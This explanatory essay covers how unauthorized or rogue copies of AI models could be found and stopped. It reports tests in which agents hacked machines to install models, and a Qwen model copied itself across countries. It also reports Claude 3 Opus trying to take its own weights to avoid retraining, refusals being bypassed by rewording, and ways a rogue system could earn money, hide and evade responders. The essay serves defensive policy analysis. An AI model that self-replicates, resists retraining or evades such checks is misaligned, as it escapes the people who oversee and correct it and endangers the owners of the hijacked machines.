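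In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Many of the companies have commercial reasons to oppose a ban. Google publishes its own open models, and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run them.

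An incident that same month supports their argument about defense. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked some of this work because they misclassified it as an attack, so Hugging Face also used open-weight models. A developer of closed models could avoid this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But the June order cut off those defenders too, and only some US organizations regained access to Mythos after two weeks.

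Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later in a blog post, rejecting the claim that open-weight models make it easier to develop safeguards. He wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models. Still, the results on retraining support him on one point, since researchers can test a safeguard more thoroughly on an open model but can't make anyone keep the safeguard in place.

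Microsoft and Nvidia made a similar concession in a joint paper in October, writing that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. Help Net Security covered the paper in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A company that downloads such a model may have to supply its own filters, monitoring and access controls. Publishing the weights therefore moves some of the cost of containment from one developer to everyone who runs the model responsibly, while anyone who wants to misuse it avoids that cost.

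The Hugging Face case is a good reason to have capable open models available, but not a reason to publish every new model immediately. A developer can start with a hosted version and publish the weights later, but it can't recall weights it has already published. Suppose a six-month hosted trial would deprive users of $20 million in benefits, and there is a 5% chance that it would reveal a danger that could cause $1 billion in damage if the weights were public. Waiting avoids $50 million of expected damage, so it is worth the $20 million in lost benefits.

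That calculation assumes nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model during those six months. Open models trail the leading closed ones by only about four to seven months, so the assumption may be wrong. If an equivalent were certain to appear after three months and do the same damage, waiting would only postpone the harm. The delay would still help if defenders used the three months to repair the systems at risk.

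## What does it cost to find and stop copies that run without permission?

A copy of a one-terabyte model could be stored on a $100 disk, but it does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes expensive chips. The model's weights fill at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The holder would probably use 16, because servers usually come with eight chips and the model needs spare memory to work in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rental price of two Nvidia H100 chips at $5 to $8 an hour. Sixteen would therefore cost $40 to $64 an hour, or about $350,000 to $560,000 a year.

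Smaller models are far cheaper to run. The last two rows below use the hardware and rental prices that Air and colleagues give for two of Alibaba's open-weight models.

| Model | Chips for one copy | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte model | 16 H100s | $40–64 | $350,000–561,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $44,000–70,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $1–2 | $9,000–18,000 |

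Ten thousand copies of the one-terabyte model would need 160,000 chips and cost $3.5 billion to $5.6 billion a year. Few organizations could pay that, and the companies supplying the chips would almost certainly notice. The same number of copies of Qwen3.6-27B would need 10,000 chips and cost $88 million to $175 million a year. That model is also small enough to fit on a high-end consumer graphics card, so someone could run a copy at home, where no cloud company would see it.

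A holder can avoid the rent by running copies on hijacked machines, whose owners pay for the chips and electricity. The holder then needs a steady supply of machines with the right chips and inattentive owners.

### How many copies responders have to catch

A simple model shows when a search can succeed. Responders look for running copies in repeated sweeps. Each sweep finds and stops a share p of them, and every surviving copy becomes g copies before the next sweep. Starting from N copies, the expected number after n sweeps is

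N × (g(1 − p))ⁿ

The number shrinks only if g(1 − p) is below 1, so p has to be higher than 1 − 1/g.

If there are 10,000 copies, each sweep removes 90% of them on average (p = 0.9), and the survivors double before the next sweep (g = 2), the expected number falls by four-fifths each round. It drops to 2,000, 400, 80, 16, about 3 and, after the sixth round, 0.64. If p is only 0.5, the survivors' doubling replaces the half that each sweep removes, so the expected number stays at 10,000 no matter how many sweeps the responders run.

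Some copies may still be running even when the expected number is below one. If responders find each copy independently of the others, there is about a 26% chance that at least one is running after the sixth sweep. A seventh sweep would reduce that chance to about 6% and an eighth to about 1%.

Searching more often can be as useful as searching more thoroughly. If copies double every ten days, they multiply by 1.6 in a week and by 8 in 30 days. To reduce the number of copies, responders who sweep weekly need to catch just over 38% of them each time, while those who sweep every 30 days need to catch more than 87.5%.

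The model assumes that all copies are equally easy to find, which is probably its worst simplification. In a hypothetical case, 9,000 of the 10,000 copies run on ordinary rented servers, where a sweep catches 95% of them, while the other 1,000 are well hidden and a sweep catches only 20%. Both kinds double between sweeps. The first sweep stops 87.5% of all copies, and the rest double to 2,500 before the second. After three rounds of sweeping and doubling, about 4,100 copies would be running, nearly all of them hidden, compared with about 156 if every sweep had caught 87.5%. A high catch rate in the first sweep may therefore mean only that the responders caught the copies whose holders were careless.

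The model also leaves out the links between copies. One seized server can lead responders to others, so p may rise during the search. The number of chips available limits growth too, since 10,000 copies of even the smallest AI model in the table would need over ten million chips after doubling ten times. The model counts only running copies, but someone with a copy saved on a spare disk can start it again after the last running one stops, so responders may have to repeat the search months later.

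Finally, removing each copy costs more as copies become rare. If responders have to check a million servers at $10 each, a sweep costs $10 million no matter how many copies it finds. In the example with p = 0.9, the first sweep removes 9,000 copies at about $1,100 each. The sixth removes about three, at roughly $3.5 million each. Responders would be tempted to stop early, but with g = 2 a few remaining copies could grow back to 10,000 in about a dozen rounds without sweeps.

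### Rogue replication

So far the copies have had a human holder who pays for them and decides where they run. In rogue replication, an AI system does both itself, making and maintaining copies outside human control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this scenario in November 2024 and treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

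According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, such a system would need to be able to earn money, obtain computing power, install and maintain copies on new machines, and adapt when someone tried to stop it. Shutting down a server still stops the copy on it, so the paper goes too far in claiming that shutdowns become ineffective once an AI system can do all this reliably. Whether responders can shut down servers often enough depends on p and g.

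*AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024), a skeptical essay by a security specialist, considers how a rogue system could earn money. It could do freelance writing or programming, or claim the bounties that companies pay for reports of security flaws. A single bounty can bring in tens of thousands of dollars. At the prices above, $20,000 would run one copy of Qwen3.6-27B for at least a year, but a one-terabyte model for only two or three weeks.

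Crime could bring in much more money. Rohlf puts the average ransom paid to criminals who lock up a victim's data at about $5 million in 2024, enough to cover nine to 14 copies of the one-terabyte model for a year. He gives no source for the figure, and an average of ransoms paid leaves out the attacks that earned nothing. The comparison still suggests that income needn't be the main obstacle for a system that is good at crime.

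A rogue system also has to spend the money on chips without attracting attention. Renting is quick, but it requires an account, a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. If the system spread its copies across many cloud companies and false names, each customer would look small. Buying chips and running them in private buildings would avoid the cloud companies' checks. But a system without a body would need people to sign the lease, install the servers and pay for an unusual amount of electricity, and any of them might reveal the operation.

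Rohlf thinks a rogue population's legitimate earnings would probably not be enough to train new models. If so, the population would fall behind as ordinary developers released better ones. But it could replace its own weights with those of a newer open-weight model. It is debatable whether the result would still be the same AI system, but responders would have to stop it either way.

Developers now give this threat less weight when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as an ability that would require stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. The tests described below suggest that models have become much better at replicating, and neither policy change implies otherwise.

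METR has since studied a related problem inside AI companies, examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the agents these companies used plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission). It says they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

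Those findings are fairly reassuring about copies inside a company, where the responder owns the machines, keeps the logs and can switch everything off. A responder looking for copies on other people's machines has none of these advantages.

### Pursuit, and who would do the pursuing

Skeptics of rogue replication argue that escaped copies would have to work at the fringes of society while security companies, police and intelligence agencies constantly pursued them. A rogue system would have to spend much of its income replacing lost accounts and machines, money that an ordinary company could put into growth. If the system committed crimes for money, its victims would have reason to report it. If it ran entirely on one cloud service, that service could shut it down with a single decision.

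Finding and stopping an unauthorized copy requires someone with both the authority to act and a reason to do so. A cloud company will quickly cut off a customer who uses a lot of computing and doesn't pay. It may be slower to cut off a paying customer on an outsider's claim that the customer's software is an escaped AI model. One copy of a one-terabyte model would bring the company $350,000 to $560,000 a year. Its staff may also doubt that they are allowed to look at what a customer is running. Whether the law should require them to check is a separate policy question.

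*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that organizations can govern their own agents, but no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere once agents spread across many organizations' machines. The paper adds that the copies' actions may still be attributable to the organization that first deployed them. That organization might have the best reason to stop the copies, but it has no right to enter other people's computers.

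How much these gaps in authority matter depends on how the copies behave. A system that breaks into computers or steals money gives police a clear reason to seize servers. Intelligence agencies have dealt with foreign hackers and networks of hijacked machines for decades, and would probably act against a system they considered a threat to national security.

A law-abiding system would be harder to stop. Some legal scholars have argued that an American limited liability company could operate without a human owner. An AI system might use such a company to earn money and rent servers, possibly without breaking any law. The developer could still claim that the weights were stolen, as it could against a human holder. Cloud companies can usually refuse customers they don't want, and card companies can pressure businesses by threatening to stop processing their payments. These steps are cheap, but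 each requires someone to notice the system and care enough to act.

The cost ratio can therefore differ enormously between two copies of the same model. For a copy on a rented server, the cloud company might spend $200 checking a report and closing the account. If the system then spends $1,000 on a new identity and means of payment, the marginal ratio is 0.2, which favors the responder. A copy on a hijacked server might cost $20,000 to investigate and remove. If the system can replace it with three one-hour attempts using a $2-an-hour chip, the replacement costs $6 and the ratio is over 3,000.

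These figures are invented, and the second case leaves out the cost of finding another suitable server. Still, they suggest that responders should make renting difficult early, since they have the advantage there. But making chips harder to rent also gives a rogue system more reason to hijack them.

Finding and stopping unauthorized copies can't solve the problem permanently if good models are freely available, because people may deliberately release agents with instructions to survive and spread. Responders could remove one population completely and face another from a different source the next week.

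### What current models can do

The ability to replicate affects how quickly surviving copies multiply, which is g in the model above. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, which tests the separate abilities that replication requires, such as passing identity checks at financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

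The models did best on the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated services such as payment processors where possible. It concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

UK AISI designed the tests mainly to show when a model can't replicate. If a model fails a necessary step, it probably can't replicate. Success at every step doesn't prove that it can, because a real system would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The results are also more than a year old.

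Other researchers have tested the whole process in simpler conditions. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts, but it didn't have to break into the machine it was copying itself to, because the researchers had given it direct access.

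Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade also tested the break-in. They instructed an agent to break into another computer, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests. The table excludes attempts in which the agent refused the task.

| Model controlling the agent | Attempts without a refusal | Working copies |
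|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of themselves because their own weights are on their developers' servers, where the agent can't reach them. Their results therefore measure skill at installing a model on someone else's computer, and only the Qwen results show a model replicating itself.

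Refusals greatly reduce some of the rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 attempts, so it produced a working copy in only about 7% of all attempts. But refusals would give responders little lasting protection, because anyone who holds an open-weight model can cheaply remove them. Air and colleagues found that rewording the task was sometimes enough to avoid a refusal. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 runs from about 20% to 50%.

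In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The three copies took two hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and didn't intervene until they ended the experiment. The demonstration shows that the process can repeat, but one successful chain isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

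The researchers made all these targets easy. They planted a single, simple security flaw in each machine and left out the defenses that real companies use, such as software that detects intruders. The machines also exposed login details in a way that real ones rarely do. Every target had suitable chips and enough disk space, and the agents knew its address in advance. A system outside the laboratory would have to find such machines, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle. Few servers reachable from the internet have the right chips.

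In Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly says the experiment's results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He adds that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be conspicuous. This applies to the model used in the experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose files take up about 119 gigabytes.

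Air and colleagues accept that the transfers, the sudden use of chips and the scanning of networks are all detectable. But companies that work with AI routinely move large model files and start new models. The agents also transferred and set up the files in different ways, so responders couldn't rely on one pattern. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure cited in the paper. In ten days, a single chain making one copy every hour could make 240 copies if it always found another suitable machine.

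The test results can be put into the removal model. If each copy makes one attempt between sweeps and succeeds 33% of the time, g is 1.33 and responders need to catch more than 25% of the copies. At Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, they would need to catch about 45%. With hourly attempts and daily sweeps, a 33% success rate would multiply the copies nearly a thousandfold between sweeps, and responders would need to catch 99.9% of them. But the copies would run out of easy targets long before they multiplied that much, so the number of vulnerable machines with suitable chips probably matters more than the success rate.

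That number may grow if capable models can run on more kinds of machine. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published experiments with often poorly secured household devices that connect to the internet, including smart ovens and TV boxes. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps needed to spread to such devices, but struggled to complete them all in sequence. In simplified tests that left out some of the security steps, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence.

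Anthropic expected small models to replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It also expected such systems to spread slowly. Memory would be one constraint. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes even when each weight is compressed to four bits, which is probably more than an oven or a cheap TV box can hold. A rogue system may find such devices more useful for hiding its software or getting into other machines than for running a capable model.

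A model that can replicate may not try to, and whether it tries seems to depend heavily on specific circumstances. UK AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave models access to a cluster of machines, and over half of those tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that described its developer's plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

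Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes research from September 2025 arguing that a system's danger depends far more on its goals, its persistence and the tools it can reach than on its ability to copy itself. This is a reasonable objection to using the success rates to measure danger, but it is less reassuring about human attackers, who can supply the goals and tools themselves.

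### The comparison with botnets

Responders have already dealt with software that spreads to other people's computers. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that take instructions from an operator, usually without their owners noticing. A campaign against copied AI systems might resemble the campaigns against two well-known botnets, Conficker and Emotet.

The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in late 2008. Infected machines looked for instructions at a changing list of web addresses. A coalition of technology companies, researchers and the organizations that manage internet addresses worked out the list in advance and registered or blocked many of the addresses. This kept the operators from using much of the network, but the worm stayed on many computers for years because their owners never removed it. The full cost is hard to establish because the coalition's members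 largely contributed their own staff time.

The malware Emotet first appeared in 2014 and became a service that criminals used to break into companies' computer systems. In January 2021, police in several countries took over its servers and used them to send infected machines an update, which removed the malware that April. By November, criminals were rebuilding the network of infected machines.

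Both operations were efficient because the infected machines depended on a few central points. If a $5 million operation against such points neutralizes a million machines, it costs $5 per machine. An AI system that runs entirely on the hijacked machine needs no instructions from elsewhere, and removing 10,000 such copies one at a time at $5,000 each would cost $50 million. Responders would regain some of the efficiency of the botnet operations if the copies coordinated through a shared server or drew on the same account.

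Conventional worms, programs that spread by themselves, tend to rely on one or a few security flaws. Once enough owners repair those flaws, the worm can't spread much further. In the Palisade demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B used a different flaw on each machine. A capable agent could look for another flaw after owners repaired the first, so one repair might do much less to stop it.

Rohlf gives several reasons why large worm outbreaks became less common after the 2000s. Software became harder to exploit, companies fixed it faster, and computers became more varied. Responders learned to redirect infected machines' traffic to servers they controlled. Attackers also began to save valuable flaws for quieter operations, since a worm's repeated behavior makes it easier to detect. Most of these pressures would also apply to AI systems. But Rohlf wrote in 2024 that no existing model had the skills to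 exploit software in real time, and he judged replication extremely unlikely partly for that reason. Tests in the past year have considerably weakened this part of his case.

AI copies should be easier to find and stop than botnets. A botnet program is small and runs on almost any computer, whereas a capable model takes up many gigabytes and needs powerful chips. Responders could focus on machines with such chips and ignore most of the internet. The owners of those machines also have a strong reason to cooperate, because a copy uses computing power they pay for. Someone with an infected home computer might never notice, but a company that rents out chips by the hour has to account for them.

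Anything left behind after a takedown matters more with AI, because leftover model weights are still fully usable, while a computer infected with Conficker is of limited use to an operator who can no longer reach it. Police could also remove Emotet remotely because the infected machines accepted updates from its servers. Rohlf suggests building something similar into AI models, such as a way for other computers to identify them or limit their abilities. He acknowledges that people who want a model to spread could remove the feature or never include it. It would work best against an escaped copy of a responsible developer's model that had not yet learned to remove the feature itself.

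## What can force achieve against one data center, and against copies in many places?

A government can stop an AI system by destroying the machines that run it or cutting off their power, without finding out who holds its weights. How well this works depends mostly on how many places those machines are in.

Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips working closely together, so developers put billions of dollars' worth of hardware at single sites. Suppose one site has the 160,000 chips needed to run 10,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $4.8 billion. An attacker that disabled the site's power supply would stop all 10,000 copies at once. If the copies ran in 10,000 different places, the attacker would have to find each one before stopping it.

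### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter one another by threatening such attacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The scheme concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state about to build it would threaten its rivals, because the state could dominate them if it controlled the AI and would put everyone in danger if it didn't. The rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait, and a state that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that do AI research without people. Even a tenfold speedup in research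 would fit a decade of progress into a year, and rivals who waited might not get another chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe actions a state could take against an AI developer. The state would begin by spying on the developer's staff and messages. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. The victim might not notice, because the results of a training run are hard to predict. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on the data center, and finally wider hostilities or threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

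*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an earlier proposal that relied on an international agreement whose signatories would be willing to destroy a violator's data center with an airstrike. Such a plan assumes that outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress, and that stopping a project at that level prevents AI smarter than people.

MAIM also depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call the "relative ease" of sabotage. They don't estimate what an attack would cost, only what protection would. They argue that nobody can currently defend a data center above ground against hypersonic missiles, so a state would have to bury it. Building underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the machines there would be difficult, and adding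 many more chips later would be harder still. A rival could also recruit an insider or sabotage the site during construction.

Suppose an attack costs $1 billion, including years of intelligence work, and burying the site costs an extra $100 billion. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is then 0.01. Even if the attack cost ten times as much as expected, it would cost only a tenth of the extra spending on burying the site.

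The threat of attack alone could also delay a rival. If an ordinary data center takes 18 months to build, a buried one would take four and a half to seven and a half years, so a state that buried its project as a precaution would lose three to six years.

The case that cyberattacks could easily disable an AI project is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, but spying on a project is much easier than disabling it. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. The main constraint has been a shortage of experts, which he expects AI to ease.

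### Detection, attribution and escalation

A state has to know which projects to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress. DeepSeek's R1, which needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, surprised senior US officials in January 2025. Conversely, a country that bought chips for a national cloud service might appear to be racing toward superintelligence.

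False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a rival has 50 large data centers and only one hosts a dangerous project. If intelligence analysts recognize that project 90% of the time and wrongly suspect 5% of the harmless sites, they can expect 0.9 correct alarms and about 2.5 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of their alarms would be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to reduce such errors, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, but reliable AI inspectors of this kind don't exist yet.

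Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They have a point, since rivals would be suspicious of each other even without MAIM. But a policy of sabotage like MAIM makes each false alarm more dangerous, so it needs better intelligence than a policy of watching and waiting.

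Speed makes detection harder. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that automated AI research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years. They add that states could agree on earlier warning signs, and that a threat can work without an exact threshold. They compare such a threat to American warnings that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, which also leave the threshold vague.

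*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because it may be unclear who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, so the attacker's identity doesn't matter. This is convincing if a state only wants to stop a project, but less so if it wants to deter future ones, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for bad luck won't be deterred by it. The victim might also blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

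Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. It may therefore prefer to take the chance. Suppose superintelligence is worth $1 trillion to a state, the project costs $50 billion, and sabotage would succeed 90% of the time. The expected gain is still $100 billion, twice the cost. The threat deters this state only if sabotage would work more than 95% of the time, or if failure also brings punishment. A $500 billion punishment for failure would turn the expected profit of $50 billion into an expected loss of $400 billion. This may be why the ladder ends with threats against other targets.

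Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to continue, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. They also believe few states would persist in practice.

Rehman and colleagues warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. The attack would then account for only a small part of the total cost. If a $1 billion strike carried a 1% chance of starting a war that cost the attacker $10 trillion, the expected cost of war would be $100 billion. That would erase the strike's cost advantage over a $100 billion underground site. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance and build large data centers far from cities. These steps could limit casualties and misunderstandings,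 but they wouldn't prevent the attacked state from retaliating.

### Destroying a site and recovering a model

A strike on a data center destroys chips and power equipment but not backups held elsewhere. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so even an unfinished model could survive. The developer would resume training once it had enough chips at other sites.

This is only a partial objection to MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay superintelligence for some years while states develop better ways to verify each other's promises. If a strike delays a rival by 18 months, the rival's surviving weights may also lose most of their commercial value, because published models will probably have caught up by then.

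Delay is much less useful once a dangerous model is finished. An owner who lost 160,000 chips could still restart one copy of a one-terabyte model on 16 others. The attack would reduce the number of copies the owner could run, but to recover the model, the attacker would still have to find the backups. A raid that captured the staff and their records might help with that search, whereas a missile could destroy the evidence.

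Backups of a model's weights help the owner recover from a strike but give thieves more places to steal from. SL5 facilities protect against theft partly by keeping weights inside a few isolated buildings, which makes a successful strike more damaging. An owner can encrypt a distant backup and store the key separately, but must then protect the key from both theft and destruction. A state that fears missiles more than spies would reasonably keep more backups than a company that is more worried about spies.

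The owner can also spread its chips over several data centers. If it has five equal sites and loses one, the remaining work takes 25% longer, assuming the others can take over. If it has only one site and loses it, the work stops until the owner finds replacement chips. But training across distant sites is slower and harder to organize, even if nobody attacks.

States disagree more about whether they want their rivals to have such protection than about whether it works. Hendrycks and colleagues favor agreements against heavily fortified data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited US and Soviet missile defenses. They fear that a state with a protected project would no longer worry about sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient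 and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, a strategy that doesn't depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down.

Chip factories are an even more concentrated target than data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. This would slow growth, but existing chips would keep running and finished models would remain usable.

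### Reaching copies everywhere

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a rogue system that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, chose three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, alone and on a global scale. He left out missile strikes and high-powered microwaves because they seemed too difficult to use everywhere.

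The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear warheads in space, producing a brief, intense electric field on the ground. Wires and antennas would pick up the energy and pass a voltage surge to connected electronics. At the field's peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, an antenna one centimeter long would receive 500 volts, which can destroy small components.

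Buildings would protect much of the equipment the attack was meant to destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, so the same antenna would receive around 50 volts. Large computing facilities may have similar protection. Long power lines collect far more energy, so the attack could cut off power to homes and hospitals while many of the targeted chips survived. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

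The United States would also need many warheads. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but only about 100,000 would receive at least three-quarters of the peak field. Larger warheads don't help much, because the field stops growing above a certain explosive power. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The military would have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and it is not known how long that would take.

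The pulse would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. The rogue system might restore itself from backups or continue operating through shielded robots, while people would have lost the power and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. He says responders who know which data centers to target would do better to cut the power.

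Shutting down the internet would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The networks that make up the internet constantly tell their neighbors which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks withdrew this information together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and their monitoring systems might reverse the change automatically.
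- **Names.** The domain name system translates a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all 12 shut down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, once other servers' stored records expired. An AI system could avoid the problem by saving the numerical addresses.
- **Cables and exchanges.** Responders could disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks exchange traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private connections.

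Vermeer thinks the internet's domain name system might be the easiest to attack, but a capable AI system would also find that attack the easiest to avoid. Physically disconnecting networks would be more robust, though he doubts anyone could do it everywhere in time. Without preparation, any effective shutdown would seriously harm finance, public safety and the control of essential services.

Even a partial internet shutdown could slow replication considerably. A one-terabyte model that takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second would take more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. The shutdown would not stop copies that are already running, and the short messages they use to coordinate would still get through. In the removal model from the previous section, slower copying lowers g, the growth of surviving copies between sweeps. But responders use the internet too, so a shutdown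 could also lower p, the share of copies they catch.

The third option is to send specialized AI after the rogue system. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, leaving less for the machines' owners as well. Another version, "hunter/killer AI", would break into infected machines and remove the rogue system.

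The hunter/killer system and the digital vermin would both need excellent hacking skills and the ability to withstand a capable opponent. People would have to keep control of the hunter/killer system, but the restrictions this required might make it too weak to win. A kill switch in the digital vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it. One advantage for the responders is that they could give their system whole data centers, while the rogue one would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer considers specialized AI relatively more promising than the pulse or the shutdown, though still highly speculative.

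Vermeer suggests that responders could release the specialized AI first, then restrict the internet to keep the rogue system from spreading again, and use the pulse only if everything else failed. If they shut down the internet first, that AI would have trouble reaching the infected machines. He doubts that even all three measures would be enough, so he emphasizes prevention and plans made with other countries before a crisis.

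### Emergency measures short of global disruption

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests less drastic steps that could begin earlier. Responders would try to locate the machines running a rogue system, for instance by their internet addresses. Cloud companies, financial services and freelance platforms would check customers' identities or require proof that they were human. Governments could also find and fix security flaws in advance and urge people not to help the system.

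Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively simple to turn off a system that remained inside data centers, but they don't know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. For that case, they suggest research on electromagnetic pulse weapons, widespread cyberattacks and shutting down parts of the electrical grid. They also recommend automatic safeguards in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that one failure doesn't cause others.

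Their ratings of available technology show a similar divide. They see no technological obstacle to monitoring or restricting chip use at the level of a data center. But they think even working prototypes are lacking for controls built into chips and for monitoring consumer computers. Governments could therefore prepare for an emergency in data centers much sooner than for one on millions of personal machines.

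Preparation would also have to cover how to choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour simulated crisis meetings that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, including 17 current or former government officials, played senior advisers to the US president.

The crisis began with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, drones, water and power. The participants didn't know who was responsible. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example near Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, so if they misidentified the attacker, they could make an enemy of a country whose help they needed.

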